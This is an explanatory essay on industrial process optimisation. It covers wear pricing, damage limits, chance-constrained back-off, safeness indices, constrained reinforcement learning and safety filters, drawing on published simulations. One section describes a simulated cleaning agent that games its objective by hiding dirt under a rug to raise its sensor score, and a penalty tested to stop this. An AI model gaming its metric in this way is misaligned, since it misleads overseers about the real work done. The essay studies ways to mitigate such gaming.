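Suppose a compressor needs a $2,000,000 overhaul after every 40,000 hours at normal load. Each hour of normal running then adds $50 in wear. Running the compressor harder earns an extra $60 an hour but doubles the wear, which costs another $50 an hour. The net gain is $10 an hour, so an optimiser that includes the cost of wear will choose the extra load.

The company must also stop production during each overhaul, which costs another $1,000,000. Each overhaul therefore costs $3,000,000 in total, and normal wear costs $75 an hour.

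| | Overhaul bill only | Overhaul bill and lost production |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of normal wear, per hour | $50 | $75 |
| Extra income from the higher load, per hour | $60 | $60 |
| Extra wear from the higher load, per hour | $50 | $75 |
| Net result of the higher load, per hour | $10 gain | $15 loss |

The decision changes when the full cost of an overhaul passes $2,400,000, the point at which normal wear costs $60 an hour. An engineer who left out $500,000 of lost production could make the optimiser choose the wrong load for years. But if the company can overhaul the compressor while the plant is shut for another reason, no extra production is lost and the price of wear returns to $50 an hour.

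An optimiser with an exact model of wear can still lose profit if it puts the wrong price on that wear. *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging* (Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues, 2024) simulated a battery that bought electricity when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive. The optimiser had a perfect model of how the battery aged, but it priced ageing from the purchase cost. For example, if the owner retires a $1,000 battery after it loses 20% of its capacity, each percentage point lost would cost $50. Using a price that didn't match the revenue lost to ageing could reduce profit by 30–50% compared with the best case.

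With no interest, the best price for battery wear was about six times the one based on purchase cost, and at an interest rate of 5% it was about three times. Kumtepeli and colleagues attribute this to the revenue the battery could still earn. With no interest, the battery earned about six times its purchase cost over its life, so using up a tenth of that life gave up revenue worth 60% of the purchase cost.

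The simulation counted the revenue from a single battery and stopped when it wore out. Many owners can replace or repair their equipment, so multiplying the price of wear by six may not be right for them. To see how much this matters, suppose the compressor earns $200 an hour at normal load and $260 at the higher load, before the cost of overhauls, and that overhauls cause no lost production.

| | Normal load | Higher load |
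|---|---|---|
| Average profit per hour if the company keeps overhauling it | $150 | $160 |
| Total earnings if nobody will overhaul it again | $8.0 million | $5.2 million |

If the company keeps overhauling the compressor, normal wear costs $50 an hour and the higher load is better. If the plant will close when the compressor wears out, each hour of normal wear uses up an hour that could have earned $200, and the higher load is much worse. The wear model doesn't show which case applies, so the owner has to specify it for the optimiser.

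Kumtepeli and colleagues also tried updating the price automatically, using the average revenue per unit of ageing over the previous year. This earned €1,528.9 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, almost the same as the €1,529.3 from the best fixed price. But the simulation used only one year of electricity prices, so past revenue presumably predicted future revenue unusually well. They caution that the method works only if recent revenue is representative and ageing is slow and smooth.

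### Limiting wear until the next stop

A limit on damage can be more practical than a price if the maintenance date is already fixed, as it often is for undersea equipment, where unplanned repairs are very expensive. Verheyleweghen and Jäschke, in *Oil production optimization of several wells subject to choke degradation* (2018), simulated three oil wells whose flow passes through choke valves. Injecting gas into a well makes the fluid lighter and increases production, but it also speeds up the flow, so the sand in it wears the valve away faster.

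Companies commonly protect these valves by setting a maximum rate of sand production, often low enough to cover the worst case. Verheyleweghen and Jäschke instead limited each valve's total erosion to 0.5 millimetres before the next planned maintenance and let the optimiser choose when that erosion occurred. If maintenance is five years away and a valve loses 0.3 millimetres in the first two years, it can lose only 0.2 millimetres in the remaining three, so the optimiser has to slow the erosion from 0.15 to about 0.07 millimetres a year.

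The simulated optimiser produced more in the early years because the objective discounted later income. It reduced production later because the reservoir pressure was falling, and injecting more gas to compensate would have worn the valves faster.

In earlier work, Verheyleweghen and Jäschke found that the limit on damage is always active at the optimum, meaning that the optimiser uses up the whole allowance by the maintenance date. If the repair ship arrives six months late, the valve has to keep working with no allowance left. The limit therefore has to be well below the erosion at which the valve would fail, and it has to be revised if the maintenance date moves.

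Because the amount of sand was uncertain, Verheyleweghen and Jäschke compared planning for the worst case throughout with planning for 65 possible combinations of sand and reservoir behaviour. The first approach earned $6.75 billion and the second $6.91 billion, about 2.5% more. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously. In both cases, they assumed that sensors measured the erosion perfectly.

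Limiting wear and putting a price on it can lead to the same settings, because every active limit has a shadow price, but the two methods respond differently when conditions change. If the oil price doubles, an optimiser with a fixed price on wear will erode the valves faster, because the extra oil is now worth more than the wear. An optimiser with a fixed limit may produce the oil sooner, but it can't exceed 0.5 millimetres of erosion.

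Jha and colleagues wrote the maintenance date into the reward of their RL controller. At each step, the software predicted how long the simulated motor's shaft would last if the voltage stayed the same. It compared this remaining useful life with the time left until the chosen end of life, nine seconds after the start. For example, if the software predicted four seconds of remaining life two seconds into a run, when the shaft should have had seven, the controller lost reward in proportion to the square of the three-second difference.

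Including predicted failure in the reward helps overcome the short horizon of discounted learning. The controller made a decision every 0.01 seconds with a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of only 0.2 seconds. It could still manage wear over nine seconds because the prediction affected its reward immediately. A controller for a furnace tube could use the same method to respond each hour to a failure years away, if the prediction was good.

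The experiment is weaker evidence than the longer life might suggest, because the wear model was simple and known in advance. Wear was also proportional to speed, so the shaft would turn through the same total angle before failing at any speed, and the controller made it last longer by turning it more slowly. The reward penalised voltage, speed and current, and gave the error in remaining life a hand-chosen weight of 100, but it had no term for useful work. A factory would have to add production to the reward and decide how much output an extra day of life was worth.

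### Planning production and maintenance together

If the maintenance date is flexible, the optimiser can decide whether to run a machine gently or repair it sooner. A single calculation covering every control move and every repair would usually be too large, because valves respond in minutes and machines wear over months. In the battery-pack factory, Li and colleagues therefore used two layers. The upper layer chose each day's maintenance hours, and the lower scheduled production every hour using MPC. Before choosing a maintenance plan, the upper layer used the MPC model to calculate how it would affect production and electricity costs.

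A machine's health affected its output and energy use as well as its risk of failure. At a health of 0.6, a machine could process only 60% as many units an hour as when new, and the most sensitive machine used 40% more electricity per unit. An optimiser designed only to save energy would therefore have had some incentive to maintain these machines. Many kinds of damage create no such incentive. For example, a furnace tube close to rupture can heat oil as efficiently as a new one.

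Li and colleagues compared their system with a fixed maintenance schedule over five simulated days. Every machine had to end each day with a health of at least 0.6.

| | Fixed schedule | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | $1,233 | $1,167 |
| Maintenance cost | $2,000 | $1,300 |
| Total cost | $3,233 | $2,467 |
| Hours of maintenance | 20 | 13 |
| Average health | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Joint planning cut the total cost by 23.7% and left the machines healthier with less maintenance. This is possible because a fixed schedule can waste maintenance. A machine that processes 150 units a day loses 0.075 of health, while an hour of maintenance restores at least 0.15. If that machine were serviced for an hour every day, about half the work would be wasted because its health can't rise above 1, and other machines would receive none.

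The size of the saving is doubtful, though. Li and colleagues describe the fixed schedule as one hour a day on each of two machines, which is 10 hours over five days, not 20. At $100 an hour for maintenance and the same energy cost, the fixed schedule would have cost $2,233, less than joint planning. The model also left out sudden and random failures, and five days is too short to show whether the machines would last longer.

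Wiebe and colleagues allowed for random wear in simulated chemical plants. Each unit could run in two or three modes, which differed in their average wear and in how much that wear varied. In one plant, a heater could complete a batch in nine hours with an average of 1 point of wear, or in three hours with an average of 3 points. It failed when its total wear passed 80 points. If every batch caused the average wear, the heater could complete about 80 slow batches or 27 fast ones before failing.

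The optimiser had to find a plan that would work for any wear rate within a chosen range. A wider range gave more protection against failure but required earlier maintenance. At average demand, allowing for some of the uncertainty in the wear rate increased the number of maintenance actions by 22%, and allowing for almost all of it increased the number by 56%. The increase from allowing for almost all of it was 25% at low demand and 64% at high demand, because busier units wear out faster.

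Wiebe and colleagues chose the range that minimised the cost of the plan plus each unit's probability of failure multiplied by the cost of repairing it. The best range covered roughly the middle 40% of possible wear in a single step. This is less risky than it seems because the plan assumed wear at the top of the range in every step, while real high and low values would partly cancel out. The cheapest plan still accepted some failures, which is reasonable if a failure means only a repair bill and some lost production.

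Altinpulluk and colleagues also included the effect of one machine's wear on another. In their model, a machine's rate of wear combines its natural rate, an amount that rises with its load, and an amount that rises with the wear of connected machines. Servicing a worn gearbox early can therefore be worthwhile even if the gearbox would last another year, because doing so slows the wear of the shaft and bearings beside it.

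The wear parameters came from vibration measurements on real rotating machinery run to failure under heavy loads. Different plans were then simulated under 100 patterns of wear. The table shows how much less the full model cost than versions that left something out.

| What the simpler model left out | Saving from using the full model |
|---|---|
| Effect of load and effect of connected machines | 50.8% |
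| Effect of connected machines | 23.5% |
| Effect of load | 41.1% |

Leaving out the effect of load was the more expensive mistake, and a throughput optimiser with no damage model also leaves it out. But the simulated machines had both effects, so the simpler models were bound to do worse. The percentages show what ignoring these effects could cost where they exist, but they don't measure how strong the effects are in a typical factory.

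Here too, more caution helped only up to a point. As the model allowed for more uncertainty, costs first fell because there were fewer failures, then rose because the model scheduled unnecessary maintenance and restricted production to guard against very unlikely wear.

### A catalyst that reportedly lasted longer

Some evidence from a working plant suggests that an optimiser can make a catalyst last longer. In its *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), the trade magazine PTQ describes an RL system that the software company Imubit supplied to a speciality chemical producer. Running a reactor under more severe conditions converts more feed at first, but the catalyst loses its activity sooner. According to the article, conventional control software has a horizon of only a few hours and works the same way whether the catalyst is new or nearly spent.

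Imubit extended its model's time horizon from one or two hours to five days, long enough to distinguish a brief rise in yield from the faster decline that followed. The RL controller used this model to maximise economic performance over the catalyst's whole life. It ran the reactor harder while the catalyst was fresh, then more gently to slow the decline.

Total yield over the catalyst's life rose by about 1.9%, and PTQ reports that the catalyst's effective life also increased, but not by how much. The author is a consultant at Imubit, which sells the software. The article doesn't report how many catalyst batches were compared or whether the feed was equally pure before and after. Purer feed could account for some of the gain, because the controller also adjusted the feed composition and the model showed that the purity of one ingredient affected catalyst life.

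In another of the magazine's examples, Imubit's software predicted how quickly deposits would build up inside a refinery furnace's tubes. These deposits insulate the oil from the heat, so the tube metal gets hotter. Operators used the forecasts to adjust the firing and the flow through each set of tubes, and furnace-related downtime fell by about 33%. The refinery also increased its average conversion, so part of the benefit went to extra output rather than longer equipment life.

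Catalyst decay and deposits suit this kind of optimisation. A decaying catalyst lowers the yield, which the plant measures every day, and deposits raise a temperature that operators already watch. The company also replaces the catalyst or cleans the furnace regularly, so the software has data from many complete cycles. A crack growing inside a vessel wall has no such routinely measured effect, and there is no similar record of repeated cycles to learn from.

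### When the health estimate is wrong

Most equipment provides much less data. In a doctoral thesis on health-aware control, Verheyleweghen (2020) writes that health measurements are inaccurate and scarce because of their cost, and that degradation models are often poor or don't exist.

One approach is to treat a machine's health as hidden and estimate it from several sensors. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) divides a machine's life into stages and estimates the current one. In its model, only maintenance can return a machine to a healthier stage, so one unusually good reading can't make a worn machine look new. The modelled rate of wear also depends on how hard the machine is run. The optimiser then chooses the operating conditions and the maintenance together.

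Suppose such a model gives a pump a 70% chance of being healthy, 25% of being worn and 5% of being close to failure. An optimiser that used only the most likely stage would treat the pump as healthy and might increase its load. Using all three probabilities would let it compare the 5% risk with the value of the extra output, and the risk could cost more. But the model needs examples of machines in each stage. This one was developed with a public dataset of simulated engine degradation, and a plant with ten pumps and no recorded failures has no comparable data.

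Adding one kind of damage to an objective can also increase another kind that the objective leaves out. If the compressor's owner includes a charge of $50 for every running hour but none for starts, the optimiser will tend to stop the machine whenever it earns less than $50 an hour. The compressor might then stop most nights, like the boiler in the earlier fatigue example, and the repeated starts could cause cracks long before the overhaul.

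The health estimate is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Imubit used the change in yield over five days as a proxy for the catalyst's loss of activity. According to the article, running the reactor harder raises yield at first, so a controller that measured the change over two hours could count the damage as an improvement. The five-day window prevents this error, but the controller could still favour a change that raised yield for two weeks and harmed the catalyst afterwards.

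As in the earlier boiler trial, the setting that looks best tends to be one whose estimate is too favourable. Suppose 20 settings earn the same income and cause the same wear, but the model's wear estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20%. The optimiser will choose the setting with the lowest estimate, which will be about 37% too low on average. The maintenance plan will then be too optimistic, even though the model is right on average across all 20 settings.

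Engineers can correct the model by inspecting the equipment. If a tube has lost 0.3 millimetres and the model predicted 0.2, they can raise the modelled wear rate and bring the next inspection forward. Random inspections of equipment that looks healthy are especially useful, because a model that underestimates damage will not trigger an inspection.

### Why a price doesn't work for a catastrophe

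A wear price works for the compressor because the company overhauls it every few years, learns the true cost of the wear and can correct the price. If the price was 20% too low, the company has lost some money and the machine is more worn than expected.

The probability of a rare explosion is much harder to correct. Suppose running a pressure vessel hotter earns an extra $60 an hour but adds a small risk of a $1 billion accident. If the added risk is one in 10,000 a year, its expected cost is $100,000 a year, or about $11 an hour, and an optimiser would run the vessel hotter. At one in 1,000, the expected cost is about $114 an hour, and it would not do so. At the higher risk, 100 such vessels running for ten years would produce only one extra accident on average, so the company could hardly tell from its own records which estimate was right.

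An average cost also doesn't show whether the company and the people affected could recover from a failure. A company can pay for a $2,000,000 overhaul out of normal income, but a $1 billion accident might bankrupt it, and no later profit can compensate the people killed. Wiebe and colleagues' method, which multiplies the probability of failure by the cost of repair, suits a worn heater because both the company and the heater's operators can recover if it fails.

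Putting a price on wear and risk also makes the optimiser accept more of both when output is more valuable. This makes sense for wear, but few owners would want the chance of killing their staff to rise with the product's price. If that price triples, the extra load on the compressor earns $180 an hour, which justifies $75 of extra wear. Running the vessel hotter would also earn $180 an hour, so the optimiser would accept even the one-in-1,000 risk.

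Every safety limit implies a price on risk, because a stricter limit would always reduce risk a little more but also reduce output. When companies design a plant, they do compare costs with risks, but they can consult specialists, include harm to people outside the company, and leave the resulting limits in place when prices change. An optimiser given a price for explosions would repeat the comparison every few hours, using whatever estimate of the risk it had.

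For some equipment, the optimiser needs both a price on wear and a limit on it. A refinery can use the cost of a new furnace tube to price the wear from running the old one hotter. It should also set a separate limit so that it takes the tube out of service well before a burst is likely, however much it could earn by running the tube for another month.

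## How can an optimiser be made to keep its distance from safety limits?

An optimiser tends to run a plant at its limits because the most profitable operating point usually lies there. Engineers who want a margin have to build it into the optimisation problem, much as they do with the cost of wear. They can tighten each limit by a calculated amount, set a limit on a single score for the condition of a whole unit, train a learning controller to keep violations rare, or check every action before it reaches the plant.

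### Back-off and chance constraints

Back-off is a deliberate distance between a setpoint and a limit, kept to allow for uncertainty. Engineers often calculate it from a chance constraint, which replaces the usual requirement *g* ≤ 0 with a probability:

> P(*g* ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the chance of breaking the limit that the owner accepts. If the variation follows a bell curve, this becomes an ordinary limit on the average:

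> average ≤ limit − *z* × standard deviation

The multiplier *z* depends only on ε and is 2.33 when ε is 1%. For the furnace with a 600 °C limit and a standard deviation of 4 °C, the back-off is then 9.3 °C and the highest permitted setpoint is 590.7 °C.

The table shows other choices of ε, using the earlier shadow price of $500 a day per degree. In the last column, the model wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 2 °C.

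| ε | Setpoint | Time above 600 °C | Cost of back-off per day | Time above 600 °C with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 593.4 °C | 438 hours a year | $3,300 | 21% |
| 1% | 590.7 °C | 88 hours a year | $4,700 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 587.6 °C | 9 hours a year | $6,200 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 585.1 °C | 1 hour a year | $7,400 | 3% |

A 1% risk lets the furnace spend about seven times as long above its limit as it did when the operators kept it at 588 °C. In the last three rows, each tenfold cut in ε means running the furnace only about 3 °C cooler.

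A wrong model does more damage. With an allowed risk of ε = 1%, it leads to a setpoint of about 595.3 °C, and the furnace is too hot 12% of the time. Even if the owner lowers the allowed risk to one in 10,000, the furnace is too hot 3% of the time under the same model, about 300 times the intended risk. As with wear estimates, the optimiser will tend to favour settings whose variation the model underestimates, because they appear to need less back-off.

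The formula also covers only routine variation. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, a furnace set to 590.7 °C averages 595.7 °C and is above its limit 14% of the time. A further fixed allowance of 5 °C would keep that figure at 1% during the fault but would cost another $2,500 a day.

To allow for a stuck fuel valve, engineers can set a minimum time for operators to respond before the temperature reaches the limit. If the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, six minutes requires a 12 °C margin, so the setpoint can't exceed 588 °C however steady the control is. If the optimiser has to satisfy both this rule and the chance constraint, better control will shrink the statistical allowance without reducing the operators' response time.

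### When the model is still learning

A fixed back-off suits a plant whose variation engineers have already measured, but a controller that is still learning needs to stay further from safety limits where it has little experience. One way to set this distance is with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows further from the model's data.

*Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Tan, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) tested a controller that learns from each batch on a simulated polymer reactor. The controller's objective was to make as much polymer as possible. The reactor's temperature had to stay between 88 and 92 °C, and the temperature it would reach if all cooling failed had to stay below 109 °C. The controller started with data from a single two-hour batch run by a conventional controller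 and updated its model after every batch.

| | Limits applied to average predictions | 95% chance constraints |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | Severe violations of both limits | No violations in 20 simulations |
| Next few batches | Large violations continued | Violations 10–100 times smaller |
| Polymer made | High from the first batch | Much lower at first, then rising |
| Performance settled | Around batch 7 | Around batch 7 |

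The version without chance constraints made more polymer in every batch, but the gap in output narrowed. By about batch 7, both versions performed well compared with a controller that had a full model of the reactor. The version without chance constraints kept breaking limits even after its data included examples of what had gone wrong.

The chance constraints mattered only when the controller was maximising production, because the most productive temperature lies on the upper limit for most of the batch. When Tan and colleagues set the controller to hold the reactor at 90 °C, in the middle of the permitted range, it broke no limits with or without the chance constraints.

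A 95% chance constraint applies separately to each of the 144 control steps in a batch, so the probability of staying within the limit for the whole batch can be far below 95%. If the reactor sat exactly at the backed-off limit and the errors were independent, it would almost certainly break the real limit at least once per batch. The controller probably avoided violations in the first batch more by staying close to conditions it had already seen than through the chance constraint.

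The simulation had noisy measurements but no disturbances such as a change in the feed. The back-off, or extra distance from the safety limit, compensates for uncertainty in the model of the reactor. It shrinks as the model gathers data and eventually disappears, even if the cooling pump has become less reliable in the meantime.

*Integrating Dynamic Risk Assessment with Explicit Model Predictive Control via Chance-Constrained Programming* (2025) proposes adjusting safety thresholds as real-time risk estimates change. This could widen the margin around a failing pump, but it could also narrow the margin when the risk estimate is too low.

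### One score for the state of the plant

Separate limits on temperature and pressure can miss a dangerous combination of the two. The chemical engineers Fahad Albalawi, Helen Durand and Panagiotis Christofides addressed this with the Safeness Index, a function *S*(*x*) of the plant's whole state that rises as conditions become less safe. They built it into economic MPC, which maximises profit directly instead of following targets from a higher layer. The controller may choose any profitable action that keeps *S*(*x*) below a threshold. In the dissertation *Safe Model Predictive Control Formulations Ensuring Process Operational Safety*, Albalawi notes that the resulting safe region can have an irregular shape.

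Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, gives a simple index for a flash drum, a vessel that separates a mixture into vapour and liquid. The drum normally runs at 25 °C and 10 bar:

> *S* = 1000 × (temperature rise ÷ 25)² + 3000 × (pressure rise ÷ 10)²

A temperature or pressure below normal counts as zero rise. At 10.5 bar, where the relief valve opens, the pressure term alone equals 7.5, so Garcia set the threshold below that, at 6.

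| Temperature | Pressure | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 10.4 bar | 4.8 |
| 26 °C | 10.0 bar | 1.6 |
| 26 °C | 10.4 bar | 6.4 (over the threshold) |
| 25 °C | 10.5 bar | 7.5 (relief valve opens) |

Applied to temperature and pressure separately, the threshold corresponds to limits of about 26.9 °C and 10.45 bar. The third row meets both limits but fails the index.

Garcia then simulated a fault in which the valve that lets vapour out of the drum partly closes. When the vapour valve went from 50% open to 35%, the index exceeded 6 for a few seconds, the controller cut the heating to zero, and the relief valve stayed shut. When the vapour valve went to 10%, the controller did the same, but the pressure still passed 10.5 bar and the relief valve opened. This controller was following a temperature target, so the test doesn't show how the index restrains a controller that is optimising profit.

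The index depends on its designer's choices. Garcia divided the temperature rise by 25 because the drum normally runs at 25 °C. In kelvin, the divisor would have been 298, and with the same weight a one-degree rise would have added about 0.01 to the index instead of 1.6. Engineers can base the formula on a hazard study, but someone still has to decide how many degrees of temperature rise are as bad as 0.1 bar of pressure.

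### An economic controller near the edge

In *Safeness Index-Based Economic Model Predictive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Wu, Durand and Christofides (2018) tested a controller designed to maximise production rate on a simulated reactor whose reaction produces heat. The controller could change the feed concentration and the heating. Two mathematical boundaries enclosed the safe region. Random disturbances could push the reactor across them, so the controller had to steer it back at a lower level, which left a margin. The team ran 500 one-hour simulations at each setting.

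| Turn-back level, first boundary | Turn-back level, second boundary | Runs that stayed in the safe region |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 14.0% |
| 95% | 99% | 63.1% |
| 92% | 99% | 82.0% |
| 92% | 92% | 85.8% |
| 87% | 84% | 97.4% |

The first boundary mattered most because production was highest next to it. The controller kept moving towards that boundary, and almost all the escapes happened there.

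At the last setting, the controller produced 81% more than steady operation would have, so a large gain was possible even with a sizeable margin. The comparison doesn't show how much the margin reduced production, because steady operation is a different strategy from running the same controller without a margin.

Even at 97.4%, the reactor would leave the safe region about once every day and a half if every hour were like the simulated one. Leaving it is not in itself an accident, but alarms and shutdowns would be frequent. Wu and colleagues say that a real plant would need a higher figure, chosen with its hazards and backup systems in mind.

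### Sharing the index between controllers

A single controller for a large plant may take too long to calculate its next move. *Distributed Safeness Index-Based Predictive Control for Enhanced Process Operational Safety* (2017) therefore divides the calculation among several controllers that share one safeness index. In the sequential version they calculate one after another, each using the decisions already made. In the iterative version they exchange proposed moves and recalculate.

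When inputs are divided among controllers, one controller should have all the inputs that most affect the safety index, because controllers that each have only some of these inputs may fail to find a combination that keeps the index below the threshold. For the same reason, the order in which the controllers calculate their inputs matters in the sequential version.

In the earlier example of a column that feeds a reactor, a shared index that included the reactor's temperature would make the column's controller account for how saving steam affects the reactor, provided the controller had a model of that effect.

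Engineers also have to know which variables belong in the index. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* tests an index-based controller on a simulation of the refinery units involved in the 2015 explosion at Torrance, California. Engineers can use the investigation report to choose the variables after an accident, but they have to guess beforehand.

### Limits that hold on average

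RL controllers usually learn limits in a different form. In constrained RL, the software counts a cost for each violation, adds up the costs over a run, and solves:

> maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*

The budget *d* is the average cost per run that the designer will accept. A common training method combines the two quantities in a Lagrangian:

> expected reward − λ × (expected cost − *d*)

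Training adjusts the controller to raise this total. It also raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is above its allowed level and lowers λ when the cost is below it. Because λ sets the penalty for violations, the designer doesn't have to guess one.

Suppose the limit *d* is an average of one violation per run. A controller meets it over ten runs whether it has one violation in each run or all ten in a single run. If each violation is a minute above 600 °C, ten separate minutes may do little harm, but ten consecutive minutes of heating at 2 °C a minute would take the furnace from 600 °C to 620 °C, past its automatic shutdown at 610 °C.

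Bloor and colleagues argue that limits on the average are not enough for most engineering systems. They write that process plants typically need to satisfy limits at every step, both during and after training. They describe several reinforcement learning methods that use back-offs and chance constraints instead.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found that a controller can meet its violation budget on average but far exceed it in its worst runs. They trained simulated robots with five standard constrained methods and a budget of 25 violations per run, then tested each finished controller on 100 new runs and averaged the ten worst. On one navigation task, the only method to meet the budget averaged 19 violations, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also performed the task poorly, scoring 2.9, while three of the other methods scored about 25.

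They then tried stricter limits, including some aimed directly at the worst runs. On navigation tasks crowded with hazards, the worst runs came within budget only after the robots had almost stopped doing the task. Simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit did better. On the two tasks where their worst runs had been most severe, several methods brought those runs within budget while maintaining the robots' performance.

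Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst runs can be controlled when a controller can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. A furnace's temperature limit is more like the speed limit than the scattered hazards, because the controller largely sets the temperature itself. Brandner and Lucia's recipe agents sped up a batch reactor without breaking its limits, which also suggests that limits of this kind can be respected. But neither kind of robot is much like a refinery, and a plant with unpredictable feeds may be more like the navigation tasks.

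Another remedy is to give bad runs more weight by transforming each run's violation score before averaging, as *SteinGate* (2026) does. If the scores are squared, for example, ten runs with one violation each still average 1, but nine clean runs and one with ten violations average 10. This only helps if bad runs occur during testing. If one run in 1,000 ends in disaster, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of including no disasters.

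### Checking each action before it reaches the plant

Engineers can block unsafe actions one at a time instead of discouraging them during training. For example, if a learned controller selects a 10% increase in a furnace's firing, and a safety model shows that anything over 4% would take the furnace past its limit, the 10% increase can be blocked. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three methods for blocking such actions.

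| Method | What happens to the 10% increase |
|---|---|
| Action masking | The controller can choose only from increases of up to 4% |
| Action projection | The software changes it to the nearest safe action, 4% |
| Action replacement | The software substitutes another safe action, such as reducing the firing |

The last two are safety filters, because they alter an action after the controller has chosen it. With all three, nine clean runs can't offset a disastrous one, provided the safety model is right.

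In the Darmstadt heating network, a mask enforced the engines' three-hour minimum run. The learned controller met this minimum, but its runs in simulation were still much shorter, so the mask did not keep it away from the limit. Projection has the same weakness because the safe action nearest to an unsafe one usually lies on the boundary. Both methods need an added back-off.

A designer can set a mask to keep an optimiser some distance from a safety limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in a small simulated world and hides from the agent any action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. In a test with slippery ground near lava, thresholds of 1% and 0.1% made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava. An agent without a mask also learned to do the task reasonably well, but it broke the safety rule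 throughout training.

An optimiser has to look far enough ahead to act while it can still avoid breaking a limit. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle. A model predictive controller that looked five steps ahead obeyed its limit at every step until the car was too close to stop. A long enough forecast prevented this. A reactor can get into the same position if its reaction begins to produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it while the temperature is still within the limit.

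A safety filter can check whether the system could still return to a safe state after a proposed action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that simulates the action followed by a cautious fallback controller. If the simulated system reaches a known safe state in time, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

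Calculating which states are safe is difficult. According to the same paper, an exact method becomes impractical beyond six continuous variables. Bloor and colleagues note that a distillation column may have hundreds. A neural network can learn to judge which states are safe in larger problems. In the paper's experiments, a filter using such a network greatly reduced violations during training, but it has no formal guarantee.

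A filter with a wrong model can also make things worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the model and the real system can make projection correct an action in the wrong direction. Suppose a filter's model accounts for cold feed cooling a reactor but underestimates the heat the feed releases when it reacts. The filter might respond to a high temperature by adding feed.

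### A robot that hides the dirt

All these methods assume that engineers know what to limit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests whether a penalty can also stop an agent from cheating on its objective. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. Its sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug raises the score as much as removing it. Picking dirt up without taking it to the bin also raises the score.

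An agent trained on the sensor's count scored 23 out of a possible 24 and put nothing in the bin. Osei then trained another agent with a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying some at the end. It also scored 23, covered no dirt, and delivered two of the four patches.

In this world, the sensor's score always rises by the amount of dirt delivered plus the amount covered or left undelivered. The penalty counted the covered and undelivered dirt, which is exactly the part of the increase that did not come from real cleaning. Osei points out that a hard cap on that part would guarantee a minimum of real cleaning for any given score, but did not test one.

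Besides the penalty, the agent's training relied on demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's real performance fell towards that of the agent with no penalty. The paper's own accounting also shows that the final agent picked up one patch of dirt and never delivered it, although Osei writes that it abandoned none.

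This is very weak evidence about industrial plants. The agent trained and was tested on one layout with six possible actions, and the designer knew both ways of cheating. A refinery has many more ways to make a production report look good while harming the equipment, and the harm may take years to appear. The experiment does support the narrower idea that penalising a known trick can remove it without the agent being given the true objective. An engineer who knew that a controller could lower a vibration reading by changing a pump's speed might use a similar penalty.

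### What the distance costs

For the furnace, a back-off of 9.3 °C costs about $1.7 million a year at the assumed shadow price. Every production report shows that cost, but not the upsets the back-off prevents. A manager could recover about $1,400 a day by changing ε from 1% to 5%, but the furnace would then spend 438 hours a year above its limit instead of 88. Because the change involves only one number in a settings file, the cost pressure that Rasmussen described could easily lead someone to make it.

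Too much caution can also leave the optimiser with no permitted action. Tan and colleagues found that their chance constraints could be impossible to satisfy when data were scarce, which would leave the controller with no output. They therefore made some limits "soft", so that the controller could break them but incurred a penalty in its objective when it did. This keeps the plant under control, but no longer guarantees the chosen probability of staying within those limits.

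The penalty for crossing a soft limit must exceed what the optimiser gains by crossing it. Suppose running a degree hotter is worth $500 a day. With a penalty of $400 per degree, the optimiser will cross the limit whenever it can. At $2,000, it will cross only when it has no alternative. If the product's price rises until a degree is worth $2,500, the optimiser will again cross whenever it can, even though the limit and the penalty haven't changed.

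Wu and colleagues avoid some of these dead ends by including in their safe region only states from which a known backup control law can steer the reactor back towards normal. While the reactor stays inside this region, the optimiser always has at least one permitted action. A large enough disturbance can still push the reactor out, and they recommend separate backup systems for that case.

Whichever method engineers use, the optimiser will run the process up to the new limit, as it did with the old one. A furnace with a back-off will sit at 590.7 °C whenever that improves the optimiser's objective, so its margin will cover only what the engineers included in their calculation.

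For routine variation, operators can soon check the calculation against the plant's records. With ε at 1%, the furnace should be above 600 °C for about 7 hours a month. If the true figure is 12%, it will be above 600 °C for about 88 hours, a difference too large to be chance. Records can't be used to check the calculation for rare disasters, or to correct the price put on an explosion.

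## Which protections should the optimiser be unable to change, and who sets its objective?

A back-off protects a plant only while the calculation behind it is right and nobody shrinks it. Plants therefore also have protection layers that act regardless of what the optimiser calculates, such as a shutdown that cuts the fuel to a furnace at 610 °C. If the optimiser could raise that limit to avoid an interruption, a single mistake in its model or objective could defeat both the furnace's control and its shutdown.

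### Optimiser and protector

In June 2026 the process-automation consultant Sinclair Koelemij argued that an autonomous system should never become "both optimizer and protector". AI developers mostly try to make a system trustworthy, for example through training, filtering and testing. Process safety engineers assume that every operator, sensor and program will eventually be wrong, and ask whether the plant would still be safe when that happens.

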